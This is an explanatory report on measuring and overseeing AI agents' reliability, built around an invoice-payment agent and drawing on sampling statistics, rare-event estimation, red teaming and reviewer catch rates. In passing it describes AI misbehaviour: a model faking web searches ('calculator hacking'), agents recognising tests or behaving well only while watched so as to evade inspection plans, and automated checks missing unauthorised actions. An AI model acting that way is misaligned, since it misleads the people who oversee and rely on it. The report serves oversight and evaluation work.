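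| Restart, with 90% confidence that it meets the goal | 8,300 | 42 |
| Restart, with no prior | 30,000 | 150 |

Carrying the record over is better than restarting with fresh grounds for 90% confidence only if the company is more than about 95% sure the new version is no worse. Before looking at the numbers, the company should decide which of these beliefs it can defend. Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to choose beliefs because they give the most favourable result.

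### When the work changes

The agent may stay the same while its work changes. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao consider a self-driving car that has operated in a city through the winter and will now operate there in summer. They count driving scenarios instead of miles. In their example, 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer scenarios are difficult, for instance because of rain or poor visibility. On that basis they assume 90% confidence that the car is no less safe in summer, and 80% confidence that it meets its goal in each season.

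With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the reported confidence that the car fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios is about 84%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 90%. Those winter scenarios add as much confidence as about 120 more summer ones would, and further winter driving adds progressively less.

However, those confidence figures are too high for the stated beliefs. One prior that fits all of those beliefs includes a 10% chance that the car never fails in winter but has a failure rate just over the limit in summer. Under that prior, confidence after 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios is only 85%. In general, even a closely related record still deserves a steep discount.

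The comparison also depends on the new conditions being easier. The invoice company can make a similar argument if it moves its agent from foreign suppliers to domestic ones that rarely change banks, but not if it moves the agent in the other direction. The paper leaves changes to the software itself for future work.

### What the record leaves out

A principal can carry over part of a record only if the record is detailed enough. The other August 2026 paper, by Salako and Muhammad, examines records that show that a failure occurred but not what kind. Its example is a self-driving car's monitor, which decides whether to intervene and can fail either by braking when there is no danger or by missing a real danger.

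If the monitor never fails, the assessor needs the same number of correct decisions with or without the missing detail. After a single failure, an assessor who doesn't know the failure's type can regain 95% confidence with enough further successes, but one who does know it may need up to a thousand times as many, or may never regain that confidence.

An assessor can be more confident in a monitor when they know less about how it failed. They may believe that the monitor rarely fails overall but still think it possible that a good monitor never makes one particular kind of mistake. If that mistake happens, it is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good, but an assessor who knows only that "a failure" occurred misses this evidence. To correct for this, Salako and Muhammad calculate the confidence for every combination of failure types that could have occurred and use the lowest.

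The analysis accounts for missing labels but not wrong ones. It assumes that each decision has been correctly judged as a failure or not, so it doesn't account for mistakes a reviewer overlooks.

They also describe a log that would prevent the problem by recording the software version, inputs and operating conditions for each decision. The invoice company should likewise record the model, instructions and tools behind each payment, the type of invoice, and the cause of any failure. If it later changes how the agent handles foreign suppliers, it can set aside the results for those suppliers' invoices and keep the rest of the record.

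### When to keep, discount or restart a record

The company should apply the rule below separately to each kind of failure, because a change can affect one and not another.

| Decision | When it applies | Example for misdirected payments | Further clean invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | The change can't affect this kind of failure | New wording for a monthly report that a separate program writes | None |
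| Discount | Specific evidence makes the principal more than about 95% confident that the agent is no worse | A new check that can only block payments | 2,400 at 99% confidence |
| Restart | Any other change to the agent or its work | A new model, a new source of bank details, or suppliers in a new country | 8,300 with fresh grounds for 90% confidence, 30,000 with none |

If the supplier changes the agent without explaining how, the company should restart its count, since it has no evidence that the new version is at least as good. It can avoid some restarts by asking for a version of the model that stays the same and accepting updates only when they are worth the new checks.

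For common failures such as wrong cost codes, the company can skip these calculations and start a new record after every change, because building one takes less than a day.

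## Looking for rare failures instead of waiting for them

The invoice company can need 150 working days to build a new record for misdirected payments, and the agent spends most of that time on invoices that are hard to get wrong. If a supplier's bank details haven't changed, the agent only has to copy them from the company's files. If 1% of invoices involve changed details, a full test contains only about 300 such invoices. The company could instead collect or invent invoices with changed details and run them through a copy of its payment system in which no money moves.

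Waiting for failures becomes less practical as they become rarer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model to see how often it misbehaves. The paper points out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays. But even a one-in-a-million failure can happen thousands of times a day on the largest AI services, as *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) notes.

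### Testing where failures concentrate

Suppose the 1% of invoices with changed bank details account for 90% of misdirected payments. The company tolerates 1 misdirected payment in 10,000 invoices, so 0.9 of these would come from the 100 invoices with changed details. The agent can therefore fail on up to 0.9% of such invoices. By the zero-failure formula, 332 tests on them without a failure rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. The company receives only two such invoices a day, so it saves time only if it uses past invoices from its files or makes up test invoices.

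The tests provide no evidence about the other 99% of invoices. The remaining 10% of the risk depends on the assumption about where failures concentrate, and the overall limit rises quickly if that assumption is wrong.

| Share of misdirected payments that involve changed details | Overall limit after 332 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1.8 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 9 in 10,000 |

Without such an assumption, sorting the invoices saves nothing, because the company would still need the original 30,000 clean invoices, about 300 with changed details and 29,700 without. It therefore needs good grounds for the 90%. A payment system that normally lets the agent pay only accounts on file would be a good reason to expect few failures on ordinary invoices. The clerk's past mistakes are weaker evidence, because an agent may fail on invoices that people find easy.

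Statisticians call this method stratified sampling. It weights each kind of work by how common it is, as Popov proposed for driving conditions, but the tester also chooses how many cases of each kind to test. If kind k makes up a share wₖ of the work, and the agent fails fₖ of nₖ tests of that kind, the estimated overall failure rate is

p̂ = w₁(f₁/n₁) + w₂(f₂/n₂) + …

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses a similar split for the machine-learning parts of safety-critical systems, with kinds of situation such as rain at night. Applying it to a program that detects people in road scenes exposed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single pooled failure rate had hidden.

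Importance sampling extends the idea to cases where the tester can't divide the work into a few kinds. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in real use and Q(x) its probability in the test, and let h(x) be 1 if the agent fails on it and 0 otherwise. The estimate from n tests is

p̂ = (1/n) × [h(x₁)P(x₁)/Q(x₁) + … + h(xₙ)P(xₙ)/Q(xₙ)]

Each failure counts for less if the test made that kind of case more common than it really is. Suppose half of 1,000 test invoices have changed details, compared with 1% of real invoices. A failure on one of these has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so four of them give an estimate of 0.8 misdirected payments in 10,000. A failure on an ordinary invoice has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, so just one would raise the estimate to about 21 in 10,000. If the test left out ordinary invoices, the estimate would miss their failures without any sign that something was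 wrong.

### Making a model fail more often

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to language models, whose answers to the same question vary from run to run. The method alters a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more frequent, samples from the altered model, and weights each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

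Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain the model itself to produce the rare event. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as particular words appearing in the output. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, it was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the cost of retraining. With 128 samples, the estimates were still rough, and their 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16.

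These models were small, with the larger having 2.6 billion parameters. The method can also fail in the same way as the test without ordinary invoices, because retraining may make one route to the failure very common and neglect others. If the neglected routes matter, the estimate will usually be too low. Both methods also require access to the model's internals. The company's supplier may have that access, but the company probably doesn't, so stratified testing is more realistic for the company.

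Tests also have to resemble real work. In OpenAI's replays, the largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one. With a faithful environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The invoice company should therefore give the test copy the same supplier list, mailbox and tools as the real agent, which also makes it harder for the agent to recognise a test.

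### Forecasting the worst case from a small test

An agent can get a task right even when it had a real chance of getting it wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these chances to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. Its method has five steps.

1. Draw a test set, such as 1,000 queries, from the same source as the queries in real use.
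2. Estimate the probability p that each query produces the bad output, either by running it many times or from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability.

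The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel, the top of the range plots as an approximately straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues assume the scores are of this type.

Along the line, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one test query in 100 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.89, so the worst query in 100,000 should fail about 2% of the time.

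The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For two Claude models and their base models, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across these settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

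They also forecast the chance of at least one bad output in up to 500,000 queries. This is closer to what a principal wants to know, because small risks can add up over many queries. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, the researchers counted any answer that contained the keyword. Some queries were more likely than not to produce one, although none in the test set were. The forecasts anticipated this 75% of the time. Angell and colleagues' method and the one in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) could both reduce the compute needed for such measurements.

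The forecast is least reliable when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tried. They also built a game in which 0.32% of prompts were unusually effective attacks. A test set of 891 prompts usually contained at least one of these, but a set of 44 usually contained none, and no line fitted to the other prompts' scores could have predicted them.

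The proposed remedy is to train the model until its worst failures fit the forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the game and by a factor of 14 for an agent that had to avoid traps on a grid. The training needs safeguards, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest chance of leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

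The invoice company could run the agent on each of 1,000 stored invoices many times and extrapolate in the same way. But if only 1 invoice in 5,000 comes with a forged email, there is an 82% chance that none of the 1,000 does, and the forecast would describe only genuine invoices. A high forecast is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a low one is a poor reason to stop checking, because the test set may have lacked the dangerous cases.

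### When near misses predict serious failures

Near misses and mild failures provide evidence sooner than serious ones, as Waymo's minor crashes did. A well-documented example is the "disengagement" in road tests of self-driving cars, when a human driver in the car takes over because something seems wrong or because the car has detected a problem and handed over control. California required companies to report disengagements, and the rate fell as the technology improved.

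Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and found the forecasts useful for planning tests, but they argue strongly against using them to decide whether a car is safe. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly because they are nervous or the ride is uncomfortable, and they miss some dangers that pass without consequences. As the car improves, drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, so disengagements could fall because there are fewer dangers or because drivers are less alert. A company judged on its disengagement rate also has an incentive to lower that rate rather than make the car safer.

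California has since changed its reporting rules. A revised draft replaced annual disengagement reports with reports of system failures that affect driving, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. The state updated its regulations on April 28, 2026 (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that stakeholders wanted the new measure partly to avoid over-reporting of routine deactivations unrelated to safety.

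Even real accidents don't form a simple scale from mild to severe. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) found that the rates of fatal and non-fatal vehicle crashes can differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000 within particular scenarios, so a fixed ratio between the two could be wrong by a factor of ten. In crashes involving automated cars, *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) links minor injuries to conflicts with other road users, especially vulnerable ones such as pedestrians, while more serious injuries are linked more to speed. This weakens the case for using injuries in Waymo crashes to predict deaths, although the two still share many causes.

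Near misses are better evidence when a serious failure can happen only if a near miss gets past the last safeguard. The probability of the serious failure is then the probability of a near miss multiplied by the probability that the last safeguard fails. Suppose a program blocks payments to unconfirmed accounts, and a payment can be misdirected only if the agent tries to pay an unconfirmed account and the program fails to block it. In 10,000 invoices, the agent makes 20 such attempts, and the program blocks them all. The upper bound on the rate of attempts is 0.29%. If the program also blocks all 299 test attempts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%.

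Multiplying the two bounds gives at most one misdirected payment in about 34,000 invoices. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 90%. Reaching the same conclusion from payments alone would take about 79,000 clean invoices. The calculation assumes the test attempts are as hard to block as the real ones. If a fraudster persuades staff to confirm a false account, the agent and the program will both accept it, and the attempt won't be counted as a near miss.

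In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) multiply a longer chain of probabilities to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They keep the prompts with the worst results, try variations of these, and repeat until they reach the severity they are looking for. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds correspond to 1 prompt in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 runs and no access to the model's internals. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models. But their prompts came from an artificial source, so they warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

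The chain works because an answer can be slightly too long before it is far too long. Many serious failures have no such intermediate stages. Yang and colleagues give the example of deleting important data, which an agent either does or doesn't do. Sending a payment to the wrong account is similar. An agent that never comes close to this mistake in testing may still make it the first time it sees a convincing forgery.

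### What attackers' success rates show

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means trying to make an agent fail on purpose. One successful attempt proves that a failure is possible and often shows how to prevent it, but it doesn't show how often the failure would happen when nobody is trying to cause it. As Jones and colleagues point out, a determined search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others because the testers looked in the wrong place.

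Attack results are also a poor guide to whether a new version is better in ordinary use. OpenAI tests its models on conversations that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues checked whether these tests predicted if each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the tests predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance. Replays of ordinary conversations did so 92% of the time for the same categories.

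We can infer that an agent that resists attackers is even safer with ordinary work only if the tests include every kind of ordinary case. If each kind's share of the tests is at least 1/k of its share of ordinary work, the failure rate in ordinary work is at most k times the rate in the tests. For example, k is at most 2 when half the tests are randomly chosen real invoices. But if all the tests are forged emails, no k is large enough, because the tests never include cases such as an honest invoice with a smudged account number.

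A low success rate for attackers does limit the risk from similar attacks. If none of 299 forged emails misleads the agent, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such emails would succeed. If 1 in 500 real invoices comes with such an email, these emails would misdirect fewer than 1 payment in 50,000 invoices, a fifth of what the company tolerates.

This calculation assumes that the 299 emails are independent and typical of future attacks. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model under test, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the chance rose from less than one in a million to 19%. The company therefore needs to vary the wording of the emails as well as the schemes, since testing the agent on 299 copies of one forged email would give little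 evidence of how it would handle a reworded version.

Real attackers can also try again. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its most likely reply. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. If a forged email has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a fraudster who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who finds an email that works will send more like it. The company should limit repeated attempts and shouldn't assume that attacks will stay rare.

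### Failures nobody thought to test for

All these searches depend on someone's idea of what might go wrong. Checking a random sample of real work depends on it less, because a reviewer may notice a failure nobody had anticipated. Williams and colleagues automatically searched their replays for unfamiliar misbehaviour. The search would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. They acknowledge that this is limited evidence, since it involves a single, fairly common behaviour. Old conversations may also fail to reveal problems that arise from a model's new abilities. If the invoice agent starts answering suppliers' emails, the stored invoices won't test how well it does so.

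A random sample can put an upper bound on the total risk from unforeseen causes, but that bound falls as slowly as it would with any other clean record. After 10,000 randomly chosen payments without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 go astray for any reason a reviewer would notice. That bound is three times the rate the company tolerates, and clean tests on changed bank details can't lower it without an assumption about the other invoices. The company can reduce the risk sooner by limiting the damage from any failure, for example by capping how much the agent can pay out in a day.

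## Spending a limited amount of review

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the invoice company's clerk checks every invoice and notices every failure. In practice the clerk will miss some failures, and each review takes, say, $2 worth of time. The company needs to know how much it can learn from those reviews and which invoices to review.

### Catch rate and audit rate

A failure enters the record only if the reviewer notices it. If the agent fails with probability p and the reviewer notices a share c of failures (the catch rate), the record shows failures at a rate of only pc. The zero-failure formula then applies to pc instead of p, so 95% confidence takes about 3/(pc) clean reviews.

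If the reviewer checks only a random share a of the agent's work, the audit rate, the agent has to complete about 3/(pca) interactions.

If a clerk checks one invoice in ten and catches 80% of the misdirected payments among them, the company would need 37,500 clean reviews to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. At 20 reviews a day, that takes seven and a half years and 375,000 invoices. The lower audit rate reduces the number of reviews per day but not the total needed, and most payments go out unchecked in the meantime. An agent that failed at exactly the tolerable rate would misdirect about 37 payments over those years, and the clerk would notice three of them on average.

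### How much reviewers miss

People who supervise agents can have very low catch rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user to approve each command before running it. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. Anthropic's automated check, which uses an AI model to review commands, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

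The testers also became less careful as prompts accumulated. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The table shows how many clean tasks a principal would need at each catch rate to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 299 |
| Automated check | 89% | 336 |
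| Testers early in a session | 17% | about 1,760 |
| Testers overall | 13.6% | about 2,200 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | about 6,000 |

Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it published the study to support making the automated check the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and people would probably miss more of the subtle ones. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests make people careless, but points out that the check still let 11% of the commands through. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claim that the check defeats attacks hidden in content the agent reads.

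In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are safe and a careful user would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests they read plans more closely, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

The automated check's own catch rate depends on the kind of failure. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses the researchers examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the user as having consented. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

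Adding a human reviewer to the automated check would have helped very little in the study. The check allowed 116 dangerous commands, and people stopped only six. If the two had missed commands independently, people would have stopped about 16. AI reviewers can also miss the same things. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges that, because of shared errors, amounted to about two independent votes. A principal who uses two reviewers should therefore measure how much they catch together, because multiplying their miss rates will usually underestimate how much both miss.

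Reviewers catch more when failures are common. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught 66% of them. The players knew they were looking for threats, so the comparison with Anthropic's testers is loose. Players also blocked many safe commands, including 45% of requests to clear out old build files. The false alarm rate matters too, because a reviewer who blocked everything would catch every threat but make the agent useless.

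More review can even make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found this by modelling reviewers who tire as requests accumulate, though it did not test real people. For example, if the share of failures a clerk caught showed the same fall, from 17% in the first 50 reviews of the day to 5% after that, reviewing all 200 invoices in random order would catch 8% of the day's failures. Reviewing only the 50 riskiest would catch 15%, provided those contained 90% of the failures.

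A clearer display of an agent's steps doesn't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface for reviewing those steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### When the reviewer's work hides the agent's mistakes

A good reviewer can make an agent look more reliable than it is. If the invoice agent picks the wrong cost code on 6% of invoices, and the clerk finds and fixes three quarters of those, only 1.5% of the finished invoices are wrong. That is within the company's 2% tolerance, so the company might stop the reviews. Wrong cost codes would then rise to 6% and cost $3 per invoice. Misdirected payments at their tolerable rate would cost another $2, so the company would lose $5 per invoice to failures and save only $4 on review.

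Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. The raw record is the agent's results before anyone fixes them, and the corrected record is the results afterwards. If r is the raw success rate, then

corrected success rate = r + (1 − r)c

In Azevedo's example, the agent succeeds 66.7% of the time and the reviewer catches 70% of its failures, so the success rate after correction is 90%, which makes the agent look 35% more competent than it is. In a reconstructed software project, correction raised the success rate from 62% to 90%. In simulations, a rule that set the agent's authority by its corrected record gave it 36% too much authority.

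These results come from theory and simulations that assume a fixed catch rate and agents that don't adapt to the reviewer. But masking will occur wherever people fix mistakes before anyone counts them, because it follows from simple arithmetic.

By the same arithmetic, if an agent has a raw success rate of 55% and its reviewer has a catch rate of 65%, the reviewer has to check at least 85% of the work to deliver 80% success. Reviewing everything would deliver only 84%, so a principal who requires 90% needs a better agent or a better reviewer.

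The corrected record may not even show when an agent improves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the harm of missing an error. In the basic model, the reviewer checks less as the agent improves, and the share of errors left after review stays the same until the agent is good enough not to check at all. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time and one that is wrong 20% of the time would then have identical corrected records, as long as the reviewer still checks both.

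The company should therefore save each invoice as the agent left it and count the clerk's corrections. If the clerk corrects 4.5% of invoices and catches 75% of errors, the agent's failure rate is 4.5%/0.75, or 6%. The catch rate is hard to find because the errors the clerk missed aren't in the record.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The company can measure the catch rate by planting errors and counting how many the clerk finds. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes two ways to make them. The company can alter correct outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce errors unlike the agent's own. It can also reuse mistakes that the agent made and someone later corrected. These look natural but are in limited supply. Mixing the two kinds makes planted errors harder to recognise.

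Experts also miss many planted errors. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a paper.

If the clerk finds 80 of 100 planted errors, the best estimate of the catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 71% to 87%. A cautious company would use 71%, which raises the number of clean reviews needed for misdirected payments from about 37,400 to 42,300. It should also make sure a planted payment can't leave the bank if the clerk misses it, and exclude planted errors from the agent's record.

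The kind of error matters as much as the number. Players in Wauters's game missed 12% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of commands that unnecessarily read passwords and other credentials. The company therefore needs to plant wrong bank details as well as wrong cost codes, and measure the catch rate for each separately.

Planting too many errors makes the clerk look better than they normally are. At the tolerable rate, the agent misdirects a payment about once every 50 working days. Two planted errors a day would make such payments a hundred times as common, and the clerk would probably become more alert. The company can plant errors rarely and wait longer for a reliable estimate, or keep planting them for as long as it relies on the clerk, so that the clerk keeps working under the conditions in which the catch rate was measured.

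Yin and colleagues prove that if a company pays reviewers only for the accuracy of the finished work, the payment needed to keep them checking grows without limit as the agent improves. This is because a reviewer who accepts a nearly perfect agent's output without checking it will almost always be right. A bonus for finding planted errors avoids this problem, because its value depends on how many errors the company plants, not how many the agent makes. The proof assumes that reviewers weigh pay against effort.

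A reviewer's effort can also drop suddenly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose how carefully to check an AI system's output. Tiny differences in workers' ability to find errors can change their best choice from checking to not checking. Lijo found a similar all-or-nothing pattern in an experiment with an AI reviewer that checked figures in company briefs. When told that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when told the true rate, and missed an error in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. A catch rate measured last year may therefore be far too high now, especially if the agent has since earned a good reputation.

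### Random and risk-weighted audits

Many principals review whatever looks important. *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a blog post on reviewing agents' work, points out that this gives no measurable coverage, so nobody would notice if the failure rate doubled. A random audit solves that problem because the failure rate in the sample estimates the overall rate. The clerk checks 20 of the day's 200 invoices, chosen by a random number generator after the agent has finished.

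But a random audit spends most of its reviews on safe work. If the 1% of invoices with changed bank details account for 90% of misdirected payments, each is about 900 times as likely to go wrong as an ordinary invoice. Yin and colleagues show that the most precise estimate comes from reviewing each item with a probability proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. For a yes-or-no failure, the riskier invoices should therefore be about 30 times as likely to be reviewed as ordinary ones.

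With 20 reviews a day, the clerk would check both invoices with changed details and a random 18 of the other 198. Those reviews would cover 91% of misdirected payments, compared with 10% for a random audit. Even if invoices with changed details account for only 10% of misdirected payments, the reviews would cover 18%.

To estimate the overall rate, the company has to weight the results, as in importance sampling. A failure on an ordinary invoice counts as 11 failures, because the clerk checks only one in 11 of those invoices. The company shouldn't skip the 18 ordinary invoices to save time, because checking them can reveal failures it didn't expect.

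### Accepting work in batches

Factories have used sampling to judge whole batches for about a century. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) worked out how to protect a buyer from bad batches with as little inspection as possible. The inspector checks a random sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample has no more than a set number of failures. Otherwise, someone checks the whole batch. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the usual error rates as a 5% chance of rejecting a good batch and a 10% chance of accepting a bad one.

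The invoice company could treat each week's 1,000 invoices as a batch and call it good if 1% of cost codes are wrong and bad if 5% are. Checking 134 invoices and allowing up to three errors keeps the chances of rejecting a good batch and accepting a bad one within the usual limits. The sample costs $268 a week, compared with $2,000 for checking every invoice. A larger company would need few additional reviews, because the required sample grows far more slowly than the batch. But each batch should contain only one kind of work, since a bad process can go unnoticed when mixed with good ones.

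These error rates also depend on the catch rate. If the clerk notices only half of the wrong cost codes, a batch in which 5% are wrong has a 57% chance of passing instead of 9%. The method also usually misses rare failures. If one of the week's payments goes to the wrong account, the sample has only a 13% chance of including it.

### Dodge's continuous plan

An agent's work often arrives in a steady stream rather than in batches. Harold Dodge published a sampling plan for this case in 1943, and *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes it in two steps.

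1. Review everything until i items in a row are free of failures.
2. Then review only a random fraction f. As soon as a review finds a failure, return to the first step.

If the agent's failure rate is p and the reviewer catches everything, the share of work reviewed in the long run is

F = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ]

The share of finished work that still contains a failure is p(1 − F) if someone fixes each failure the reviewer finds. For cost codes, the company could require 55 clean invoices in a row and then review one in ten.

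| Agent's error rate | Share reviewed by a perfect clerk | Errors left by a perfect clerk | Errors left by a clerk who catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 13% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 25% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| 4% | 51% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 97% | 0.3% | 6.7% |

If the clerk catches every error they review, the finished work averages no more than 2% errors however bad the agent is, because the clerk returns to full review more often when the agent makes more errors. The company doesn't have to estimate p first. But a clerk who misses half the errors returns to full review too rarely and also leaves errors in the invoices they check, so the 2% limit no longer holds.

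The plan also masks the agent's error rate. If the clerk catches every error in the invoices they review, an agent that makes errors on 10% of invoices leaves fewer errors in the finished work than one that makes errors on 0.5%. The company should judge the agent by how often its errors send the clerk back to full review.

The 2% limit assumes that the agent's failure rate is constant. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but for the plan above the limit rises to 13.8%. An agent would reach it only if it made no errors during full review and failed every time otherwise. That pattern is unlikely in a factory, but it matters if an agent can tell when someone is watching.

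To keep the long-run average of misdirected payments that get through below 1 in 10,000, the clerk would need to see about 11,000 clean invoices in a row, or 55 working days' worth, before reviewing only one in ten. The zero-failure test takes 30,000 invoices because it gives 95% confidence that the agent itself is good enough, while this plan only limits the average number of misdirected payments that get through. If the agent became worse after the clerk started reviewing one in ten, an average of nine misdirected payments would get through before the clerk caught one, costing $180,000, unless a supplier complained first.

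### When proof costs more than it is worth

At $2 per review, the company can calculate what each level of assurance costs. The figures below assume the clerk catches every failure. If the clerk caught only 80% of failures, every figure would be a quarter higher.

| What the company wants to establish | Clean reviews | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cost codes on fewer than 2% of invoices | 149 | $300 |
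| Fewer than 1 misdirected payment in 10,000, starting with 90% confidence in a goal of 1 in 100,000 | 8,300 | $16,600 |
| The same limit, with no prior evidence | 29,956 | $60,000 |
| No more misdirected payments than the clerk makes | about 120,000 | $240,000 |
| Fewer than 1 misdirected payment in a million | about 3 million | $6 million |

With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the $60,000 would become about $440,000.

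Reviews also prevent losses, which offsets part of their cost. A review is worth its price as long as the agent's failure rate is above

cost of a review / (catch rate × loss from a failure)

If a clerk catches every misdirected payment, a $2 review pays for itself only when the agent misdirects more than 1 payment in 10,000, because each one costs $20,000. That is also the rate the company tolerates. If the clerk catches only 13.6% of them, the threshold rises to about 1 in 1,400. Lijo derives a similar threshold in minutes instead of dollars. In an example where it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten to fix it and ten hours to deal with one that gets through, checking stops being worthwhile below an error rate of 0.85%. Showing that a model's error rate is that low takes 352 reviews that find no errors.

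If the invoice agent really misdirects only 1 payment in 100,000, the 30,000 reviews will cost $60,000 and prevent an average of $6,000 in losses, so the company would save an average of $54,000 by stopping reviews immediately. But if the agent misdirects 1 payment in 1,000, the company would lose $54,000 in 14 working days without review.

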